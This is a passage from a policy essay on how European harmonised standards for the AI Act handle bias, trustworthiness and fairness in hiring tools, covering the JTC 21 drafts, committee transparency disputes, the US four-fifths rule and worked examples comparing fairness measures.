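A similar objection applies to the ISO vocabulary's definition of trustworthiness as meeting stakeholders' expectations, because stakeholders may expect less than the law requires.

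### Delays and a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The new request gave them about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed that deadline too. In September, JTC 21's secretariat blamed the delay on the complexity of the work, the time needed to reach consensus and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Its presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the request.

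The Commission had found other problems in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They were dissatisfied with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then a formal vote. The boards decided to skip the vote if the enquiry result was positive.

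In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a test misses people with career gaps. If national members approve the draft anyway, vendors could use the first version, and gain the presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it, before anyone corrects the test. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. They also had to consider how further delay would affect vendors, who without standards have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

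The enquiry can still stop a weak draft. The first draft to reach this stage under the faster procedure, on quality management, failed in January 2026. Too few national members supported it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss disputed ones.

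The finished standard, EN 18286, was on Luxembourg's list by July. On 14 October 2026 it became the first standard for the AI Act cited in the Official Journal, as Napolitano reports. It covers how a provider sets up, runs and improves a quality management system. A vendor that follows it can now gain the presumption of conformity with that part of the Act, but this does not show whether the vendor's CV tool is biased.

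Meanwhile, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for most of these systems, including hiring tools, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, moved the date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one reason for the law, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

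Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. But JTC 21 needed more time. The delay also makes rejected applicants wait sixteen months longer for the protection of these requirements.

### The draft standard on bias

JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano's article gives the most detailed public account of it. A provider that follows the draft must:

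1. identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age
2. choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify the choice
3. fix the tolerances for error before testing
4. record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

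The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all the measures at once. This is an improvement on the 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias, which lists several measures without clearly warning that they conflict. But the provider still chooses which measures to use, and the CV tool that shows no gap on equal opportunity shows a 30-point gap on demographic parity. The provider might be able to justify either choice.

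The draft is stricter about what the tests must prove. According to Napolitano, they start from the position that a system is not acceptable until the provider shows that it is. This matters when there are few test cases. Suppose the vendor will tolerate a gap of five points between the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom the tool selects:

| Test data | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
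|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 qualified men, 100 qualified women | 80 | 78 | 2 points | −9 to 13 points |
| 2,000 qualified men, 2,000 qualified women | 1,600 | 1,560 | 2 points | −0.5 to 4.5 points |

If testers presumed the tool acceptable until proven otherwise, it would pass both tests, because neither proves a gap of more than five points. If the vendor has to show that the gap is within the limit, the tool passes only the second test, because in the first the true gap could easily be ten points. Confidence intervals are only one way to apply this second rule, but any method would give vendors a reason to collect more data.

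However, a vendor would find it hard to collect 2,000 qualified disabled applicants. Because it sets its own tolerance, it could instead choose 15 points and pass the first test. Whether the rule protects small groups will depend on how closely authorities examine the reasons for a wide tolerance.

Tests of the data and of the system's output are mandatory, while tests of real-world outcomes are only recommended. For the CV tool, the output is the score and the outcome is who gets an interview or a job. If recruiters overrule high scores more often for women than for men, women could lose interviews or jobs even though the tool passes every mandatory test. A practical reason for this division is that the employer knows whom it hired and the vendor may not. But the vendor's contract could require the employer to share those results.

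Official summaries confirm that the draft contains measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, but they do not mention tolerances, the bias profile or the provider's duty to choose and justify a measure, details that come from Napolitano's opinion article. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry from the German standards body, states that the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", based on what they specified for the system. ETUC's summary similarly refers to bias that the provider or the deployer, here the employer, did not intend.

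On a narrow reading, the standard would not cover the penalty for career gaps if the employer had asked for it. That would be a serious weakness, because the applicant is complaining about something the employer wants. The list of groups at risk supports a broader reading. Disability is on the Charter's list, so the vendor would have to consider disabled applicants whatever the employer intended. DIN's word "includes" also allows for biases that someone other than the employer finds unwanted. The final text should make clear which reading is right. Neither reading would change the employer's duties under discrimination law.

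Before citing the standard, the Commission will check it against criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. These include that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. Two laboratories could reproduce a test once the vendor had chosen the measure and tolerance. It is harder to say whether a choice with written reasons is still arbitrary, and the Commission will have to decide. The underlying difficulty, as Davis and Schmidt describe it, is that a vague standard gives vendors little guidance, while a very specific one may not suit the many uses of AI.

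Napolitano notes that only the provider and the authorities can see a system's bias profile, and that people have no right to know in advance which measure a provider chose or how large a gap it accepts. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit assess their own compliance, without an outside audit before the system goes on sale. A poorly justified tolerance might therefore go unnoticed until an authority asks to see the file.

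### From one trustworthiness standard to three

In September 2025, JTC 21 still planned a single standard, prEN 18229, called "AI trustworthiness framework". By February 2026 it had split the draft into two parts, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight and the second on accuracy and robustness. Luxembourg's list from July instead shows three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. It has no part on accuracy and robustness, but it includes a separate draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision.

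The Act's requirements indicate what the three parts have to cover for the CV tool:

- **Part 1, logging:** the tool must automatically record events while it runs. If applicants complain that their scores changed overnight, the records should help an investigator find out what happened.
- **Part 2, transparency:** the vendor must tell the employer what the tool is for, how accurate it is and what could make it fail. Where relevant, this includes how well it works for particular groups.
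- **Part 3, human oversight:** a recruiter must be able to question a score and overrule it, which requires suitable controls and enough understanding to use them.

"Trustworthiness" is now only the title of the series, not the subject of any of its three parts. Vendors would therefore get a presumption that their tools meet particular requirements, not that they are trustworthy. This is probably better than a single test of trustworthiness, because an inspector can check whether a recruiter is able to overrule a score without first agreeing on whose expectations matter. It also avoids the claim that an AI system deserves trust.

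The title could still mislead people. A vendor that followed only the part on logging could advertise compliance with part of the European "AI trustworthiness framework". A buyer would need to ask which part, since good records of a tool's decisions do not make those decisions accurate or fair.

None of the main draft standards is devoted to explainability. The parts on transparency and human oversight come closest, and both mainly serve the employer and its recruiters.

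### Who writes the drafts

JTC 21 has experts from more than 20 countries, including people from large and small companies, universities, consumer groups and other non-profits. Outsiders cannot easily check the balance between these groups, because the committee's online platform lists each expert's national standards body but not their employer.

The best available figures on the makeup of JTC 21 come from a spring 2025 survey, which 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. The Commission concludes that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. ETUC warns that the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents belonged to these groups and all 49 people who did not reply worked for companies, the groups' share would fall from 51% of respondents to 38% of all eligible participants.

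The category "independents" is also unclear, because a self-employed consultant may have technology companies as clients. The survey is therefore weak evidence against the claim that industry dominates the committee, though it does not support that claim either.

JTC 21 has made more effort than most standards committees to include unions, small businesses and civil society groups. It set up a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, after a proposal from the trade union confederation ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents small companies. The group, which an ETUC representative chairs, publishes a newsletter on the draft standards. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, has experts in every working group, and Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, also takes part, as do the children's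 rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

The EU funds some of this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. The Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with a long, costly process and a shortage of people who know how standards work. They can argue in a working group for changes to the draft but cannot vote on it.

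### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, so the complaint was formally about the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

The group claimed that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice had held in 2016, and that people should therefore be able to see who writes them. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, make minutes and working documents accessible, and improve the balance of interests among those involved. The Commission's own expert groups already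 follow similar rules.

The Commission had rejected part of this in January 2025, when it told the group that data protection and copyright prevented the wide release of membership lists and minutes. It suggested that interested people could register with their national standards body and ask to take part (European Commission, 2025).

In its longer reply to the Ombudsman, in February 2026, the Commission also said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advised on the law but did not draft or vote. It would review any standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state could object afterwards. The Commission said companies had to be involved because the work needed their technical knowledge. Members of its own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that it said would exclude every company that makes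 AI systems.

The last point is a good reason not to copy that rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because an expert from an AI company could name the company and stay on the committee. Copyright is also a weak reason for secrecy, since an expert's employer is not part of a draft's text. Data protection is a more serious concern, but the committee could publish the number of experts from each company or sector without naming anyone.

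CEN and CENELEC cited their rules, under which working documents should stay within the organisations cooperating on the work. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing, without consent, who said what or who employs them. This confidentiality may make it easier for experts to change their minds or disagree with their employers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether the people who drafted a lenient tolerance would benefit from it. The standards bodies added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a newsletter and an online group.

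The Commission could read the committee's minutes but did not count them as its own records. In August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department responsible did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In its later reply, it said that five officials from that department's AI Office could open the committee's folders on the platform where the minutes are uploaded.

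Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), this was because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it subjected the standards to a meaningful review, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised her call for more openness.

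Both sides could find some support in this result. The finding clears the Commission of failing in its duties, but it does not mean that the public can see enough. The suggestions do not bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

### Access to the texts

Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so for a long time people had to pay to read texts that helped them comply with EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law.

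In its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission acknowledges that people may use the same right to obtain the AI standards. A rejected applicant's lawyer could now ask the Commission for EN 18286. But the Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It adds that releasing drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

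In an April 2026 letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), European Ombudsman Anjinho observed that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also require releasing agendas, minutes and participants' names.

The Commission's distinction makes sense for deciding what the law is, since nobody has to obey a draft, but it works less well for people who want to influence the law. By the time they have a right to a free copy of the bias standard, JTC 21 will already have decided whether a vendor may choose its own tolerance and whether it must test real outcomes. The public enquiry gives them one earlier chance to see the text, through their national standards body. In Germany, they can order the November 2026 draft from DIN's publishing company.

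## Can a standard settle the disagreement?

The European committee is deciding how freely a vendor may choose its own measure of bias. A sceptic would say that no standards committee should decide this, and could argue as follows:

1. To settle what a word requires, a standard needs a definition that somebody can test.
2. "Explainable", "fair" and "trustworthy" each have several testable definitions, which give different verdicts on the same system.
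3. Choosing among these definitions favours some people over others.
4. Choices of that kind belong to bodies that answer to the people affected.
5. Standards committees do not answer to those people.

If all this is true, standards committees should not settle what the three words require. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### Working together without a shared meaning

A standard may be useful without a testable definition, because people can cooperate while meaning different things. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed this in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted evidence about how animals adapt to their surroundings. Its patron wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers who supplied specimens wanted to be paid. They all used the same specimens and labels. Their maps had the same outline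 of California, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' showed ecological zones.

Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing. One example is a standard form on which a trapper could write down where and when he had caught an animal without knowing the director's theories.

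A record of the CV tool's selection rates could work the same way, without its users having to accept one another's ideas of fairness. The developer might use it to look for faults, the employer to prepare for a lawsuit, and an equality body to decide which companies to question.

This kind of cooperation stops working when something must pass or fail. The sociologist Lawrence Busch, in *Standards* (2011), calls a standard that separates the acceptable from the unacceptable a "filter". The museum could accept a specimen from a trapper who cared nothing about evolution, but an authority cannot both allow the CV tool on the market because it is fair in the employer's sense and ban it because it is unfair in the applicant's.

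### A standard that nobody can pass

ISO avoided the problem of passing and failing in ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility, by including recommendations but no requirements. About 450 experts worked on it, representing industry, governments, workers, consumers, campaign groups and others such as researchers. The guidance covers subjects including human rights, working conditions and the environment. Its opening section describes it as unsuitable for certification, regulation or contracts, so a company that claims to be certified to ISO 26000 is misusing it.

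This probably made agreement easier, because countries and companies with different ideas of social responsibility could accept a text they would not be inspected against. But some companies still wanted a certificate, which ISO 26000 was not designed to provide, so Denmark's standards body wrote DS 49001, a standard based on ISO 26000 that companies can be certified against.

Guidance like ISO 26000 could help vendors and applicants' groups discuss fairness, but an authority could not use it to decide whether the CV tool meets the AI Act. The sceptic is therefore right that a pass-or-fail decision requires something testable, though the test could be whether the vendor took certain steps.

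### Whether the choice favours anyone

The rival definitions may conflict less than the sceptic supposes. Separate names can remove ambiguity, evidence can show that one measure is worse than another, and a more accurate tool can nearly meet several fairness measures at once. These remedies leave fewer hard choices, but some remain. For example, the CV tool that selects 60% of one group and 30% of the other still meets equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

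Another defence is that having a common rule can matter more than which rule it is. Drivers, for example, benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, almost regardless of which side it is. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and paid particular attention to small firms.

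Many of the choices in standards are conventions, like which side of the road to drive on. The date format in a log doesn't affect who gets a job interview, but the choice of fairness measure can move interviews from one group to another. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that even standards for physical safety involve choices about values, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Busch adds that standards are a form of power that people rarely notice, since a rule in daily use comes to seem natural.

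### Who should choose

Democracies leave many decisions to unelected people, such as central bankers and medicines regulators. The EU's highest court accepts that the Commission may delegate work to standards bodies, and *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this as a fairly common way to support EU laws.

In *Europe's 'Democratic Deficit'* (1998), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that independent experts can legitimately make decisions that aim to leave everyone better off, and may make them better than politicians thinking about the next election. But he thought that decisions to take from some people and give to others need the support of an elected majority. On this view, experts may choose the log format but may not choose between fairness measures if the choice decides which group gets more interviews. Majone's defence of delegation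 therefore supports the sceptic on the choice of fairness measure.

A numerical rule can also protect people from arbitrary decisions, whoever wrote it, because outsiders can check whether officials have followed it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter found that officials tend to adopt such rules when they face distrust from outsiders. The US Army's engineers developed strict methods of comparing costs and benefits while powerful opponents were attacking their projects. By contrast, Victorian actuaries, whom people trusted to use their judgement, told Parliament that no formula could replace that judgement. But Porter also called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An applicant can check whether the CV tool stays within a five-point tolerance, but may have nobody to ask why the tolerance was set at five points.

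Standards committees face some checks. National delegations vote, the public can comment on drafts, and the Commission reviews a standard before citing it. Critics think these checks are not enough. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards, and that most people affected have no experience of standardisation. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that committees adopt these standards without democratic debate. Experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said in 2023 that industry's dominance was one of the barriers that kept civil society groups from participating meaningfully.

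The same criticisms apply to standards for toys and machines, which the EU has regulated this way for decades. But according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that judges might therefore find that the Commission had unlawfully handed its rule-making power to private bodies.

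More seats for unions and equality groups would improve the committees, but applicants still could not vote out a committee whose choices harmed them. The sceptic's argument therefore holds for a committee that picks the fairness measure or the tolerance, but it is much weaker for one that defines terms, test methods or records.

### What each kind of standard can settle

"Settling" a disagreement can mean ending it or deciding what will happen despite it. A vocabulary can end a disagreement that is only about a word, while a pass mark can decide what happens even if nobody changes their mind.

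| Source of disagreement | Vocabulary | Measurement | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, several senses | **Settles it** by naming each sense | Shows what each sense implies for a real tool | Can require people to state which sense they mean | Applies to one sense only |
| One sense, several measures | Makes clear what people are trying to measure | **Settles it** if evidence favours one measure | Can require a comparison of measures | Can make a poor measure compulsory |
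| Goals that cannot all be met | Names the goals | Shows how much of one goal the other costs | Records which goal gave way | Decides how much must give way |
| Different values | Lets people state the conflict clearly | Shows who gains and who loses | Records the choice and who made it | Decides it without ending the conflict |

If a standards committee keeps only one sense of "explainable" in its vocabulary, and a contract or law uses the word, the committee has also chosen what kind of explanation applicants will receive. People who still disagree after applying David Chalmers's test need something other than a definition to settle the disagreement.

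Measurement standards are most useful when everyone wants to know the same thing. A committee could compare recruiters' ratings with the results of a trial task and recommend whichever better predicts how well people do the job. But it could not determine by experiment whether an illness should count against an applicant.

Procedures mostly produce a written record of why a vendor made its choice. This is useful because a court or a journalist can examine the reason, and a vendor that must write one may think harder about the choice. The record doesn't resolve the conflict, though people may assume it does when a vendor displays a certificate.

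Pass marks have the greatest practical effect. If a law sets the largest permitted gap at five points, a tool with a gap of eight must change or leave the market. People can still argue about which definition is best, like the supporters of rival teams in W. B. Gallie's analogy, but the law determines which one applies.

### How a rule of thumb became a definition

Even a number that nobody meant as a pass mark can turn into one. In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule:

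impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat the difference as substantial. The employer may then have to validate the selection method, which means producing evidence that it relates to the job.

In EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers, the agencies call this a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition". They wanted a practical way to direct their attention to serious gaps. They did not rely mainly on tests of statistical significance, because such tests can miss a large real difference when an employer hires few people. Their own examples show that the ratio does not decide the matter:

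| Example | Selection rates | Ratio | Below 0.8? | Agencies' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring | Black applicants 12 of 40, white applicants 48 of 80 | 0.50 | Yes | Usually a substantial difference |
| Rejecting everyone with an arrest record | Hispanic people 90%, other white people 96% | 0.94 | No | Substantial: the figures are national, and the policy excludes Hispanic people 2.5 times as often |
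| Four hires | Women 1 of 10, men 3 of 20 | 0.67 | Yes | Too few hires to tell |

The agencies also denied that the rule permits up to 20% discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to ask further questions, and a higher ratio does not prove that an employer acted lawfully.

Computer scientists later turned the rule into a definition. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the change to a formula published in 2015, which differs from the original in several ways:

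- A ratio below 0.8 was evidence that agencies would generally consider. In the formula, a ratio of 0.8 or less is what "disparate impact" means.
- The rule covered employment decisions. The formula covers any favourable outcome, such as getting a loan.
- The rule compared each race, sex or ethnic group with the group that had the highest selection rate. The formula divides people into two groups and compares the minority with the majority.

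The last change can reverse the result. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for a job, and 70 men (10%) and 48 women (16%) get interviews. The original rule divides the men's rate by the women's, which gives 0.63, so it flags the gap. The formula divides the minority's rate by the majority's, in this case the women's by the men's, which gives 1.6, so it does not flag the gap.

Fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate these measures, then spread the number. Watkins and colleagues examined seven, and six suggested a threshold of 80%. The instructions for one, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied the same range to other measures, including false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there and then took 80% from a rival toolkit.

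Watkins and colleagues stress that the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads in total. Fairlearn accounted for more than half of these, so the figure overstates how far the toolkits spread the threshold. Downloads also do not measure how many people relied on the threshold.

Their legal criticism is stronger. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to statistical significance, and the ratio bears on only the first step of the legal test. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) gave employers similar advice about AI hiring tools, calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and suggesting that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on a standard such as statistical significance.

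The guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, when the Justice Department's legal advisers declared them unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) repeats the argument of President Trump's 2025 order that liability for unequal results pushes employers to consider race. The advisers also object to the burden of validation, since one type of study needs 34 "essential" items of documentation. They say an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under that test, a penalty for career gaps that excluded more women than men would be easier to defend.

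National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that in July the EEOC announced plans to withdraw its interpretation of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October it had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would not change the law on disparate impact, and other agencies could still apply the guidelines.

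The 0.8 threshold was never legally binding, though some vendors treated it as if it were. EEOC (2026) explains in its regulatory plan that, under the main federal law on job discrimination, the agency can make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting. Withdrawing the guidelines will not remove the threshold from software that already uses it. If a European standard on bias mentioned a five-point tolerance as an example, vendors could treat that as a legal limit too.

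### Two CV tools under one process standard

A committee can avoid that danger by writing a process standard with no numbers. Like the draft European standard on bias, it could have each vendor choose and justify its own fairness measure and set a tolerance before testing.

One vendor sells the original CV tool, which selects 60 of 100 applicants from the first group and 30 of 100 from the second. A rival sells a version that selects 45 from each. As before, recruiters labelled 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second as qualified.

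| Step | Original version | Rival version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
| Written reason | Qualified people should have the same chance whatever their group | Recruiters have undervalued the second group, so their labels are unreliable |
| Tolerance | 5 points | 5 points |
| Result | Selects 80% of qualified people in each group (48 of 60 and 24 of 30): no gap | Selects 45% of each group: no gap |
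| Verdict | Complies | Complies |
| Gap on the other vendor's measure | 30 points | 25 points (39 of 60 and 27 of 30 qualified people) |

Both vendors comply, although each tool would fail the other's measure by a wide margin. If an employer switches from the original to the rival version, 15 people in the first group lose interviews and 15 in the second gain them. According to the recruiters' labels, nine of those who lose interviews are qualified, compared with three of those who gain them. If the labels undervalue the second group, more than three of those who gain interviews are qualified.

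The process standard still does some good, since an auditor could reject a bad reason, such as "our tool passes on this measure". But sensible people hold the reasons in this case, so the vendors could display identical certificates, and an applicant would not learn from them which group each tool favours.

### Making somebody answer for the choice

One remedy is to tell the people affected what the vendor chose. In *Three Pathways*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt consider how standards bodies could handle concepts such as fairness under the AI Act. These bodies could answer the hard moral questions themselves, although they lack democratic legitimacy. They could record whatever consensus already exists, as one major standards body has usually done, but this leaves the unresolved questions to developers. Laux and colleagues prefer a third option, "ethical disclosure by default". The standard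 would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and local stakeholders would use the results to decide the moral questions.

Such a standard would require both vendors to publish their results for both measures. An employer could then see the 30-point and 25-point gaps before buying, and its staff representatives could object. This would be a clear improvement on two identical certificates. The committee would not have to decide which tool is fairer, though it would still have to decide which measures everyone must report.

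Disclosure helps only if somebody can act on it. A hospital's patients may have a council to speak for them, but job applicants usually apply alone and have nobody to represent them after they are rejected, so the employer would be the local stakeholder with the most power.

Employers may also fail to publish required bias audits. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, including impact ratios, but sets no pass mark. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

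Legislators could instead set the pass mark. A parliament might decide that no hiring tool may select qualified people from one group at less than 90% of the rate for another. Voters who thought this too strict or too lenient would know whom to blame, so the sceptic's complaint about committees would not apply.

However, vendors may design their tools to meet the number and nothing else. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* warns that a system may follow a specification too narrowly and fail the requirement behind it. If the law limited gaps in selection rates, a vendor could comply by adding unqualified women to the interview list, and recruiters could then reject them all. A single number may also suit some jobs badly. Legislators whose voters are divided may prefer to write "appropriate" and let somebody else choose.

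A standard written only for hiring could be more precise than one that must also cover hospitals and banks. It could define "qualified" for particular jobs, describe a suitable trial task and set minimum sample sizes. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) looks to more established sectors for lessons on how detailed AI standards should be, but says precise standards are hard to write for discrimination and other non-physical harms. A committee writing a hiring standard would know more about CVs, but it would have no better claim to decide whether illness should count. If each sector had its own committee, unions and disability groups would also have to follow many of them on budgets that barely cover one.

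Of the remedies, public deliberation deals most directly with conflicts of values. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, that met for five days. The jurors heard evidence and compared AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. For two medical decisions they preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. The juries ranked two potentially conflicting goals differently for different uses, but they did not settle what "explainable" means.

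A larger panel could consider the two CV tools in the same way. It could hear from employers, rejected applicants and statisticians, then recommend a measure and a tolerance for an elected body to adopt. The standards committee would then only have to write the test. This would be slow and expensive, and the organisers could influence the result by choosing the witnesses and options. A majority might also accept a penalty that falls mainly on disabled people, so discrimination law would still have to limit what the panel could recommend.
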